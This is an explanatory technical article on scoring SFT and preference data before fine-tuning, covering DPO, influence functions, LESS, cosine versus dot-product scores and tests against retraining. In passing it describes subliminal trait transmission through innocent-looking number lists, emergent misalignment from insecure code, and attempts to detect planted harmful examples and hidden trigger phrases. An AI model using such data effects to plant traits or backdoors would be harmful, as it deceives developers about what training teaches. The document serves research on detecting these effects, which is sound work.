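# Scoring fine-tuning and preference data before training, and the risks of optimising the selection rule

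## What does it mean to score training data before training?

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of general text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples to shape how it answers people. Data selection means choosing those examples. The developer scores every example on hand, known as the candidate pool, and trains on the ones that score best. The score is an estimate, made before the main training run, of how far an example would move the model toward a target behaviour, such as solving arithmetic problems, answering in Spanish, or flattering users less.

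One reason to score data before training is to train on less of it. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) scored about 270,000 examples and found that training on the top-scoring 5% often beat training on all of them. Another reason is that reading a dataset is a poor way to find out what it teaches a model. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), describes two well-known cases. Fine-tuning on insecure code made a model more likely to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In a separate experiment, a model with a hidden instruction to love owls wrote lists of numbers that no human reviewer would have flagged, and a model trained on those lists became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

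### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on pairs of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. It adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability the model gives the response after the prompt. The optimiser does this by lowering the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, usually averaged over the response's tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Each example has a gradient, the list of small parameter changes that would alter its loss fastest. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes this gradient as the update the example would contribute during training.

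SFT can only teach a model to imitate example responses, while preference data lets it learn from comparisons. Each preference pair contains a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The label may come from a person or from a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. The difference $r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$ is the explicit reward margin. The Bradley–Terry model, which is the usual assumption, converts this margin into the probability that a judge would pick the chosen response, $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a margin of 2 gives 88%.

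The older way to use such data was to fit a reward model and then run reinforcement learning, which maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as SFT left it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that both steps can collapse into one. Their starting point is that the penalised problem has a known solution, which in logarithms reads

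$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ exactly would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless, but the term is the same for both responses to a prompt and so it cancels out of the margin. Putting the margin into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), averaged over all pairs:

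$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The implicit reward $\hat r$ of a response is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that is ten times as probable under the model as under the reference has an implicit reward of about 0.23. The implicit reward margin is $\hat r$ for the chosen response minus $\hat r$ for the rejected one.

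The gradient of this loss is a bracketed term multiplied by a weight. The bracketed term pushes the chosen response's log probability up and the rejected one's down. The weight is the sigmoid $\sigma$ of the negative implicit margin, so it shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3.

This margin cannot rank anything at the start of DPO training, because the model normally starts equal to its reference and every implicit reward is zero. Selecting on it therefore requires either two models that already differ or a variant with no reference. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such variant, from a method named SimPO, which scores a response as $\beta$ times its average log probability per token.

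### The quantity that a score estimates

Let $B(\theta)$ measure the target behaviour in a model with parameters $\theta$, for instance the share of 500 test prompts on which it flatters the user. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines a behaviour in much this way, as a function from a model's weights to a number, with the added condition that the function be differentiable. A percentage of flattering answers does not meet that condition, which is one reason why gradient methods substitute the loss on a few sample responses. If $\theta(D)$ is the model that results from training on a dataset $D$, the ideal score for an example $z$ is its influence on the behaviour:

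$$\Delta(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[B(\theta(D \cup \{z\}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[B(\theta(D))\big].$$

An example's effect is the expected result of training with it minus the expected result of training without it. We use expectations because training is random, and two runs on the same data in a different order produce slightly different models. The standard name is the leave-one-out effect, because researchers more often remove the example from a full dataset than add it to a partial one. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) separates the question of how retraining without an example would change the outcome from the question of explaining one particular trained model. The retraining question is the natural one for data selection, since the model does not exist yet.

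Measuring the effect of each example in a pool of 100,000 by retraining without it would take 100,000 runs, plus one on the full set, even with only one run per example. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a compressed gradient-based score, made this kind of measurement on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, using only 1,024 training sequences. It trained the model on the full set and then with each of 50 sequences removed in turn, repeating every run with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs. The same procedure for 100,000 examples would take about five million runs.

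Those runs also give a first idea of how well scores that take little compute predict measured effects. The rank correlation was about 0.40 for the new score and 0.36 for an older one, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may come from error in the measured effects, because the effect of one example is tiny compared with the noise of training. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) makes the same criticism of leave-one-out targets in general. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) uses a test that takes less compute, retraining on many random subsets and checking whether the scores predict which subsets do well.

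Even a perfect list of leave-one-out effects would not identify the best training set. An example's effect depends on $D$ as well as on the example. The first worked solution to a type of problem may help a great deal and the tenth near-copy hardly at all, though each of the ten, scored alone against the same starting data, would look equally valuable. What the selector really wants is the best subset $\mathcal{S}$ of $B$ examples from the pool $\mathcal{D}$ (here $B$ is the budget, not the behaviour measure). Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, pose this as a minimisation problem, which in shortened notation is

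$$\min_{\mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta_{\mathcal{S}}) \quad \text{with } \mathcal{S} \text{ drawn from } \mathcal{D} \text{ and } |\mathcal{S}| = B,$$

where $\theta_{\mathcal{S}}$ stands for the model after training on $\mathcal{S}$ alone and $L$ is its expected loss on the target task. The number of ways to pick 5,000 examples from 100,000 has more than 8,600 digits. No search could try them, so practical methods mostly score examples one at a time and hope that the effects roughly add up.

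Scoring is also circular, because how much an example helps depends on the state of the model when training reaches it, and that state depends on the data already selected. Xia and colleagues avoid this by doing a short warm-up run on a random 5% of the pool and measuring examples on the resulting checkpoints. The scores therefore describe a model trained on random data rather than the one that will train on the selected data.

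### From scores to a subset

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) divides a selection method into a utility function, which maps each example to a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses the numbers to choose a dataset. The same scores can produce quite different datasets under different mechanisms. For example, if the score is the likelihood that a text comes from Wikipedia, one mechanism keeps every text that scores above 0.9, while another keeps each text with a probability equal to its score. The selection rule therefore consists of the score, the threshold or budget, and any term that rewards diversity.

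Most scores also need a target set, a few examples that represent the target behaviour, and the selected data depends on how the scores combine those examples. Nayak and colleagues compare two procedures that use the same similarities between pool and target set. "Doubly greedy" selection scores each candidate by its highest similarity to any target example and keeps the top scorers. Greedy round-robin cycles through the target examples, selecting the nearest remaining candidate to each. If one target example has thousands of close neighbours in the pool, doubly greedy selection can fill the whole budget with them, while round-robin prevents this by giving each target example an equal share of the selections.

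### Three questions about one preference pair

"Valuable" data can mean at least three things, and papers do not always distinguish them. In one example prompt, a user writes that Sydney must be the capital of Australia and asks for confirmation. The chosen response is "No, it's Canberra," and the rejected response is "Lovely guess, and yes, it's Sydney!" Suppose the selector wants a model with a warmer tone.

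Scoring a training example can mean judging whether it is good, whether the model can still learn from it, or whether it pushes the model toward the target behaviour. The same example can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, a preference pair may have a chosen response that is true but curt and a rejected response that is false but less curt. The pair is good in that its label is right. But the model will learn little from it if earlier preference training has already left an implicit margin of 3 on the pair, because its weight in the DPO gradient is then about a tenth of its starting value. If the target behaviour is a less curt tone, the pair also pushes the model the wrong way, because training favours whatever separates the two responses, including tone.

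Different tools measure these properties. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to score SFT data without reference to a target behaviour. In AlpaGasus, ChatGPT grades the quality of each example and the developer drops those below a threshold. Instruction-Following Difficulty divides the model's average log probability for an answer given the instruction by its average log probability for the answer alone. A ratio near 1 means that the instruction barely helps the model to predict the answer, so the model may still have something to learn from the example.

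Confusing a preference pair's quality with how much a model can learn from it can harm training. Huang and colleagues found a pair in a widely used preference dataset on which the reward model's margin was +6.2 and the language model's was −5.5. Subtracting the second margin from the first gives a score of 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the language model appears to have an unusual amount to learn from the pair. But the reward model had favoured the wrong answer, and the language model the right one. The DPO loss treats the label as correct, so weighting that pair heavily would have trained the language model towards the wrong answer.

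A training example can be about a behaviour without doing much to push the model toward it. *LoRIF* had an AI judge rate the relevance of retrieved training examples to a query from 1 to 5, and separately measured how much one further training step on retrieved examples raised the probability of the query's target text. Retrieval by similarity of internal representations scored 2.83 for relevance, against 2.49 for an older gradient method, but its examples raised the probability only about a quarter as much. The test used one training step rather than a full run, but a gap this large is still a reason for caution about selecting examples by topic.

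### Four families of score

Influence and gradient scores estimate how a training step on an example would change the loss on the target set. They require that set, access to the model's weights, and a forward and backward pass over every example in the pool. Reward-margin scores compare the two responses in a preference pair. The explicit margin requires a reward model, while the implicit margin requires the language model's own log probabilities and, in its DPO form, a reference model. Log-probability shift scores measure how much a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) raises the model's preference for the chosen response. They require only that prompt and the log probabilities. Activation scores use the model's internal state as it processes an example to detect features associated with the behaviour. They require open weights and a way to find those features.

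Log-probability shifts are the least compute-intensive way to estimate whether an example would move a model toward or away from a behaviour. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) call their version logit-linear selection (LLS). They argue that many examples with no visible link to a behaviour each favour it slightly, so training on enough of them noticeably shifts the model toward it. Activations can help when the selector isn't targeting a single behaviour. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) test which internal features statistically separate chosen from rejected responses. Before any training, this gives them a list of things the dataset might teach.

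Gradient-based scores are the most demanding to compute, because a full gradient is as large as the model. The common remedy is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$, trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, and uses $W_0 + BA$ in its place. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *BaLoRA* (2026) notes that $B$ usually starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the pretrained one. *LoRA* (2021) reports a 10,000-fold cut in trainable parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In the 7-billion-parameter model that Xia and colleagues used for scoring, the LoRA gradient was less than 2% of the size of the model. LoRA also makes it practical to train the extra models needed to test a score fairly.

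### Random baselines and held-out measures

Such a test needs a random baseline, which is a model trained on a randomly drawn subset of the same size. Comparing only against the starting model is not enough, since almost any fine-tuning changes behaviour somewhat. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports both comparisons for preference pairs chosen by LLS, and the target trait increased relative to each baseline. The subsets need to be the same size because, with a fixed number of passes over the data, a smaller subset also means fewer training steps. Random subsets also vary, so Nayak and colleagues draw three, train a model on each and report the average.

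It also needs a held-out test that played no part in scoring, selecting or tuning. For a multilingual question-answering benchmark, Xia and colleagues computed scores from nine target examples, one per language, and judged the result on 1,713 other questions. Nine examples are too few to represent a task well. Nayak and colleagues derive an upper bound on test loss that includes a separate term for the distance between the target set and the test data. Changing the training subset cannot reduce that term.

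A held-out measure also stops being held out if a developer uses it to choose the selection method. Wang and colleagues treat designing a selection method as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to find the method $\pi$ (here a selection method, not a language model) whose subset does best on an evaluation metric $Q$. A developer who tries twenty rules and keeps the one that does best on $Q$ therefore needs a fresh test to learn how good that rule is.

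## How do influence estimates and gradients score an example?

Influence methods estimate how including a candidate example in training would change the loss on the target set, without retraining the model. They use the model's gradients to calculate how that loss would respond if the example counted very slightly more in training, then scale the result up to estimate the effect of the whole example.

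### From leave-one-out to the influence function

The idea comes from statistics, where Frank Hampel described influence functions in 1974. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, set out the derivation. Write $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the loss on an example $z$, and suppose that training on $N$ examples finds the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss. Now include a candidate $z$ with a small weight $\varepsilon$:

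$$\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \Big[ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(z_i;\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z;\theta) \Big].$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives ordinary training, and $\varepsilon = 1/N$ adds the candidate at the same weight as every other example. If the candidate is already in the dataset, $\varepsilon = -1/N$ removes it, which is the leave-one-out experiment.

At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero. Close to $\theta^*$, the gradient of the average loss is roughly $H(\theta_\varepsilon - \theta^*)$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. This has to cancel the candidate's own gradient, $\varepsilon \nabla \ell(z;\theta^*)$, so

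$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta^* \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z;\theta^*).$$

That is how far the parameters move. Multiplying by the gradient of a target example $z'$ turns the movement into a change in target loss:

$$\ell(z';\theta_\varepsilon) - \ell(z';\theta^*) \approx -\varepsilon\, \nabla \ell(z';\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z;\theta^*).$$

Everything on the right comes from a single trained model, so one run can score every candidate.

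The inverse Hessian converts an example's gradient into a change in the parameters. The same size of gradient moves the parameters much further in a flat direction than in one where the average loss curves steeply, because moving in a steep direction quickly raises the loss on the rest of the data.

Computing $H^{-1}$ exactly is infeasible at this scale. The LoRA adapters that Xia and colleagues trained on Llama-2-7B have 135 million parameters, so their Hessian would have about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ entries. It may also have no inverse, since neural networks have many directions with no curvature and some with negative curvature. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that such fixes also change what the formula estimates, moving it away from the leave-one-out effect.

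### The first-order score

Many methods drop the Hessian altogether and treat every direction as equally curved, which leaves only the dot product of the two gradients. The same product comes out of a more modest question, about what one training step on the candidate does to the target loss. For a small step, the change in loss is roughly the target gradient times the change in parameters. Plain gradient descent changes the parameters by $-\eta \nabla \ell(z;\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so

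$$\ell(z';\theta_{t+1}) - \ell(z';\theta_t) \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell(z';\theta_t) \cdot \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t).$$

For example, a model might have two parameters, a target gradient of (0.5, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1. A candidate with gradient (1, 2) has a dot product of 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5 with the target gradient, so a gradient descent step on it lowers the target loss by about 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. A second candidate, with gradient (2, −1.5), has a dot product of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so a step on it raises the loss by about 0.05.

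Curvature could reverse the second result. Suppose the training loss curves four times as steeply along the second parameter as along the first, so the Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 4. Multiplying the candidate's gradient by the inverse Hessian changes it from (2, −1.5) to (2, −0.375). Its dot product with the target gradient is then +0.625, so the influence function predicts that the candidate would help.

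The first-order method covers a whole run by adding up these products over several checkpoints, each multiplied by the learning rate at that checkpoint. Xia and colleagues point out that this sum treats each step separately, so it leaves out how an early step changes the effect of all the later ones. The influence function has a different limitation, because it describes the end of training and assumes that the run reached a minimum.

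A gradient carries more information than a model's internal representation of a text. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, a software library for these methods, write out the dot product for one linear layer. If $a_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output there, then the dot product for examples $i$ and $j$ is

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s} \big(a^{(i)}_t \cdot a^{(j)}_s\big)\big(g^{(i)}_t \cdot g^{(j)}_s\big).$$

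A pair of tokens adds much to the sum only if the layer receives similar inputs at both and reducing the loss requires similar corrections at both. A representation method compares only the inputs, so it can score two texts about the same subject as similar even when they require opposite corrections and a gradient method may score them as opposed. The formula also saves memory on short texts because the software doesn't have to build the full gradient.

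### LESS step by step

LESS, the 2024 method from Xia and colleagues, uses the first-order score to select instruction data. Its warm-up run trains on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs (passes through the data) and saves a checkpoint after each. LESS then computes LoRA gradients for every candidate and every target example at each checkpoint.

The next step corrects for the optimiser. The one-step formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually fine-tune with Adam, which keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and another, $v$, of their squares. Leaving out some standard rescaling, an Adam step on candidate $z$ moves the parameters along

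$$\Gamma(z) = \frac{\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\nabla \ell(z)}{\sqrt{\beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\nabla \ell(z)^2}},$$

with all operations applied to each parameter separately. Dividing by the root of $v$ gives a parameter with habitually small gradients about as large a step as one with large gradients. LESS puts $\Gamma(z)$ in place of the candidate's gradient and takes $m$ and $v$ from the warm-up run. The target's gradient stays as it was, since it measures how the loss responds to whatever move the optimiser makes. With the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the candidate's own gradient has a weight of only a tenth in the numerator, and the rest is the same for every candidate.

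A vector of 135 million numbers for each example and checkpoint is still too large to store for a whole pool. LESS compresses each vector to 8,192 numbers by random projection, in which each new number is the sum of all the old ones with randomly chosen plus and minus signs. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that such projections tend to preserve dot products. The compressed gradients for the pool of 270,000 examples take up 17.7 GB. Computing them took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, but a developer can reuse them for any new target task and then rank the pool in less than a minute.

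The ranking works by subtask. LESS averages the target gradients within each subtask $j$, for example one school subject in the MMLU exam benchmark, to get $\bar g_{j,i}$ at checkpoint $i$. A candidate's score for that subtask is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i \cos\big(\bar g_{j,i},\, \Gamma_i(z)\big),$$

where $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in epoch $i$. The final score is the highest of its subtask scores, and LESS keeps the top 5% of the pool. In TyDi QA, the multilingual benchmark with one target example per language, this amounts to ranking candidates by their closest target example. For MMLU, with five examples in each of 57 subjects, it ranks them by the closest subject average.

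### Why cosine similarity replaces the dot product

The dot product depends on the size of a gradient as well as its direction, and the size depends on the length of the response. Like the loss, the gradient is an average over the response's tokens. The gradients of different tokens point in different directions, so over a long response they largely cancel out. If each token's gradient were a shared direction plus independent noise, the noise in the average for a 100-token response would be a tenth of the noise for a single token. Xia and colleagues consider this model but doubt that the noise is independent, because the tokens of a text depend on one another. Still, longer responses have smaller gradients in every dataset they plot.

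In the two-parameter example, a one-word reply might have a gradient of (4, 1). Its dot product with the target is 3, higher than candidate (1, 2)'s 2.5, even though (1, 2) points in the same direction as the target. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which reverses the ranking. Candidate (1, 2) then scores 1, and the one-word reply scores about 0.65.

In practice, selecting by dot product strongly favoured short responses. The selected responses averaged 11 tokens for MMLU, 20 for TyDi QA and 19 for the reasoning benchmark BBH, compared with 105 for random examples. On two of the three benchmarks, the resulting models did slightly worse than models trained on random data. Selecting by cosine similarity raised the average to 101 tokens for BBH, where the target answers include worked reasoning, but only to 15 for MMLU, where the answer is a single letter.

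Later work supports the change. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, found cosine scores more reliable than dot products for detecting unsafe training examples and tracing facts to their sources. But a cosine no longer estimates how far the loss will fall, because it ignores the size of the update. It can also introduce its own length bias. When Sindlinger and colleagues looked for the training sentences behind a model's factual knowledge, 22% of the top results were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to scaling all gradients to equal length, which gives a single mention of a name more weight when the sentence contains little else.

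### The original results of LESS

Xia and colleagues tested LESS on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which are now several generations old. With 5% of the pool, it beat random selection on all three benchmarks for every model, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. Later comparisons have been less favourable, and Jiao and colleagues found no advantage over random data for Llama 3 8B.

The original study is still useful because it tests the separate steps. The table gives Llama-2-7B's average score over the three benchmarks after training on 5% of the pool.

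| How the 5% was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 46.0 |
| LESS with the dot product | 45.7 |
| LESS without the warm-up | 46.2 |
| LESS with one checkpoint | 47.8 |
| LESS as published | 49.3 |
| LESS with a warm-up on the whole pool | 50.5 |

Nearly all of the gain disappears without the warm-up. That version also lacks the Adam correction, because an untuned model has no record of $m$ and $v$, but the correction accounts for little of the difference. With a warm-up on the whole pool, plain gradients averaged 49.7, 0.8 points below the Adam version.

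Some of the selected examples suggest that gradients reflect the kind of task rather than the topic. For a Bengali question about a passage, keyword matching and representation similarity both retrieved other Bengali examples, one about filling in a missing word and one about classifying hate speech. LESS retrieved an English example of answering a question from a passage. Xia and colleagues also read the examples with negative scores, which training should in theory avoid, and found no pattern that would explain why they would be harmful.

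LESS could not compensate for a pool that contained little useful data. Llama-2-13B's MMLU score fell from 55.3 before fine-tuning to 54.0 after training on the data that LESS chose for MMLU, and Mistral-7B's fell from 62.4 to 61.8. Training on random subsets lowered both scores by more.

### The assumptions behind the scores

The formulas treat the loss as linear over the distance that training covers, which is reasonable only if the steps are small. Suppose the target loss in the two-parameter example curves equally in all directions, with a second derivative of 1. A step on candidate (1, 2) at a learning rate of 0.1 then lowers the loss by 0.225, close to the predicted 0.25. At a learning rate of 1, the formula predicts a drop of 2.5, but the true change is zero because the step overshoots the minimum and the loss rises by as much as it fell. Fine-tuning uses tiny learning rates (the peak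 in LESS was 0.00002), but it takes many steps, so the errors can build up.

Scoring also relies on the model that computes the gradients resembling the model that will train on the data. The warm-up matters so much because a model's gradients change substantially at the start of instruction tuning, so those of an untuned model soon go out of date. Resemblance between different models is hard to judge in advance. Xia and colleagues selected data with Llama-2-7B and found that it also worked well for Mistral-7B. When they used three small Pythia models to select data for TyDi QA, Llama-2-7B scored 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7 after training on the selected data, against 52.7 with random data.

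Like every rule that scores examples one at a time, gradient selection relies on the examples' effects adding up. The developer also has to assume that a lower loss on a few sample responses means more of the target behaviour. Xia and colleagues tracked loss and accuracy during training and found that the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not always the most accurate. They suggest that the link is weaker for tasks with long answers, where a model can succeed with wording quite unlike the sample.

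### How well influence estimates match retraining

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the full formula, including the Hessian, to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and estimates its curvature from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, an older iterative method that can take thousands of steps, and orders of magnitude faster.

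Grosse and colleagues checked the accuracy of their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how a trained model would respond to an example while staying close to its current state. They used this function instead of retraining because earlier work had found that influence functions match retraining poorly in neural networks. They say that they do not test how well the function captures real training. Their result supports EK-FAC as a way to compute the influence formula, but it does not show whether the formula predicts what a developer would get by changing the data.

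The linear datamodelling score is the standard test of influence estimates against retraining. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the data and measure each model's loss on a test query. They then predict each loss by adding up the influence scores of the examples in that subset, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and measured losses.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, showed that a linear prediction can come close to perfect. Their method gives each training example a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and treats the final loss $f(w)$ as a function of all the weights. It then differentiates through the entire training run, step by step, to get the exact gradient of $f$, known as the metagradient. The prediction for any other set of weights is

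$$\hat f(w) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \nabla f(\mathbf{1}) \cdot (w - \mathbf{1}).$$

Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B on instruction data with random 1% subsets removed. Their predicted losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the true losses, while earlier methods' predictions were no better than guessing. *Bergson* (2026), which presents another attribution library, retrained GPT-2 400 times and obtained scores comparable to the published ones for MAGIC and EK-FAC. The straight-line approximation therefore works well for small changes to a dataset, and the earlier methods failed because they estimated the slope incorrectly.

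MAGIC still cannot score data before training, because it needs the complete training run that data selection is meant to avoid. It also works best when the random seed and data order are fixed, so that only the data varies. The tests removed 1% of the examples, whereas LESS discards 95%. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes, one metagradient yields predictions for every possible subset, but they may not be accurate for subsets that differ greatly from the full training set.

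Simpler scores can be checked against MAGIC. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) computed MAGIC scores and gradient dot products on six windows of a training run, then retrained on the same subsets to test both. The gradient dot product's correlations with the retraining results were between −0.08 and 0.21, while MAGIC's were between 0.57 and 0.99. Over full runs, however, MAGIC also failed. The size of the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which multiplies it by between 54 and 147 over 1,000 steps, and about a quarter of the scores were not finite. Clipping made them finite, but the clipped scores had a correlation of only about 0.2 with retraining, measured on 12 subsets, which is too few to distinguish that result from chance.

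Developers care most about what happens when they keep, drop or repeat high-scoring examples in a real fine-tuning run. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The target behaviour was abstention, meaning the model declines to answer a question with no reliable answer. They used 300 target queries and EK-FAC scores to find the 2.5% of training examples that should encourage abstention most and the 2.5% that should discourage it most. They then retrained each model with one of the groups either deleted or given double weight, keeping the data order fixed.

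The effects were small, inconsistent and sometimes opposite to the prediction. Trying other weights did not produce a steady relationship between weight and effect. But when Luo and colleagues kept the prompts of the selected examples and replaced the responses with refusals to answer, abstention rose consistently, and by much more than when they did the same to random examples. The scores had identified prompts that mattered for the behaviour, but had not reliably predicted what the original responses would teach. A selection rule that can only keep or drop examples depends on that prediction.

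### How well influence estimates find the right examples

Many studies plant examples that ought to matter and check whether the scores identify them, instead of comparing the scores with the results of retraining. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a mixture of 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones. The model then complied with 90% of harmful test requests, compared with under 1% after training on harmless data alone, so the harmful examples as a group were clearly responsible. Yet the three influence and gradient methods identified a harmful example as the most influential one with accuracies between 0.1% and 7.3%, while similarity of internal representations reached 97.7%.

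The gradient methods did much better when half of the data was harmful, with accuracies above 90%. They also did well at matching arithmetic problems of the same type, but badly at matching sentences expressing the same emotion and at finding the source of a hidden trigger phrase when the data contained several different ones.

Li and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that damping cancels the curvature correction. If the Hessian has few directions with substantial curvature, then $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, and the influence function reduces to a rescaled dot product. This would explain why methods with and without the Hessian gave similar results. The approximation holds in the many flat directions, but the correction still has an effect in the few with high curvature, and those may be the directions that matter.

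Another explanation is that the model may not have converged. The formula requires a model at a minimum of its loss, but it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has reached one. Across checkpoints, the accuracy of the gradient methods was low and unstable, while that of representation similarity stayed high.

Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental explanation to be that a change in parameters is not the same as a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless and harmful data each moved the parameters by a distance of 0.13, but only the harmful data changed the model's safety. This argument is weaker than the other two, because the influence function multiplies the parameter movement by the target's gradient, so two moves of equal length can get very different scores. The gap that matters is between the target's loss and the model's behaviour.

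Representation similarity has an advantage in such tests because the planted examples look like the queries. Jiao and colleagues made the task harder by adding training examples in which the model refuses a harmful request. These resemble the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour. The researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and scored each method by its average precision, where 1 is perfect. With Llama-3.1-8B, adding the refusals lowered the score for representation similarity from 0.989 to 0.585 and the score for LESS from 0.627 to 0.372. The score for WildGuard, a model trained to recognise harmful text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. The gradient methods flagged many of the refusals as unsafe, although in theory a gradient should distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer to the same request, because the two call for opposite corrections.

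Jiao and colleagues also found that no method was best on every task, and that gradients did better at tracing a false fact to the training examples that taught it. For this test, they changed names so that shared words would not identify those examples. With the same model, gradient cosine placed 63% of the relevant examples in its top 50, twice the share for keyword matching, though representation similarity did equally well.

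Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without any sentence that contained a particular grammatical construction or stated a particular fact. For the test items that only the full model got right, they checked what share of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed data. The share reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for sentences with words like "himself", and at most 35% for facts.

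Many of the apparent misses were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it can still help a model learn "The boy hurt himself." Tests that count only examples of the planted kind may therefore understate how well a method works. K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, was the best of the three methods on all four grammatical constructions, and the plain gradient comparison was consistently the weakest. This is evidence that including curvature, through the Hessian, helps, although the models were small and each result comes from a single training run.

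Averaging over a whole text may be part of the problem. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts and tested whether attribution methods could find the documents that stated them. One method, EK-FAC, recovered 70% of the documents when each fact appeared in one document, but 45% when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents. The evidence for a fact was in just a few tokens, and the usual loss gives those tokens little weight once the model has learned them. If the model assigns a token probability $p$, the gradient of its loss contains a factor of $1-p$, so a token predicted with 99% confidence contributes a hundredth of what it would without that factor.

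Removing that factor and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The better loss also helped in a retraining test on a separate benchmark of real facts, where deleting the top-ranked documents cut the model's accuracy by 30% with standard EK-FAC and by 46% with both changes. It is less clear that the fix would help select data before training, because a confidently predicted token at that stage is one the model has already learned, and giving it little weight is probably right.

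### Pruning preference data for a reward model

The same formula applies to preference pairs, with the loss on a pair replacing the loss on a response. The pairs can train either a reward model or, through DPO, a language model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, used the formula to clean a reward model's training data. They cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of preference data is noisy, so there should be many pairs to remove.

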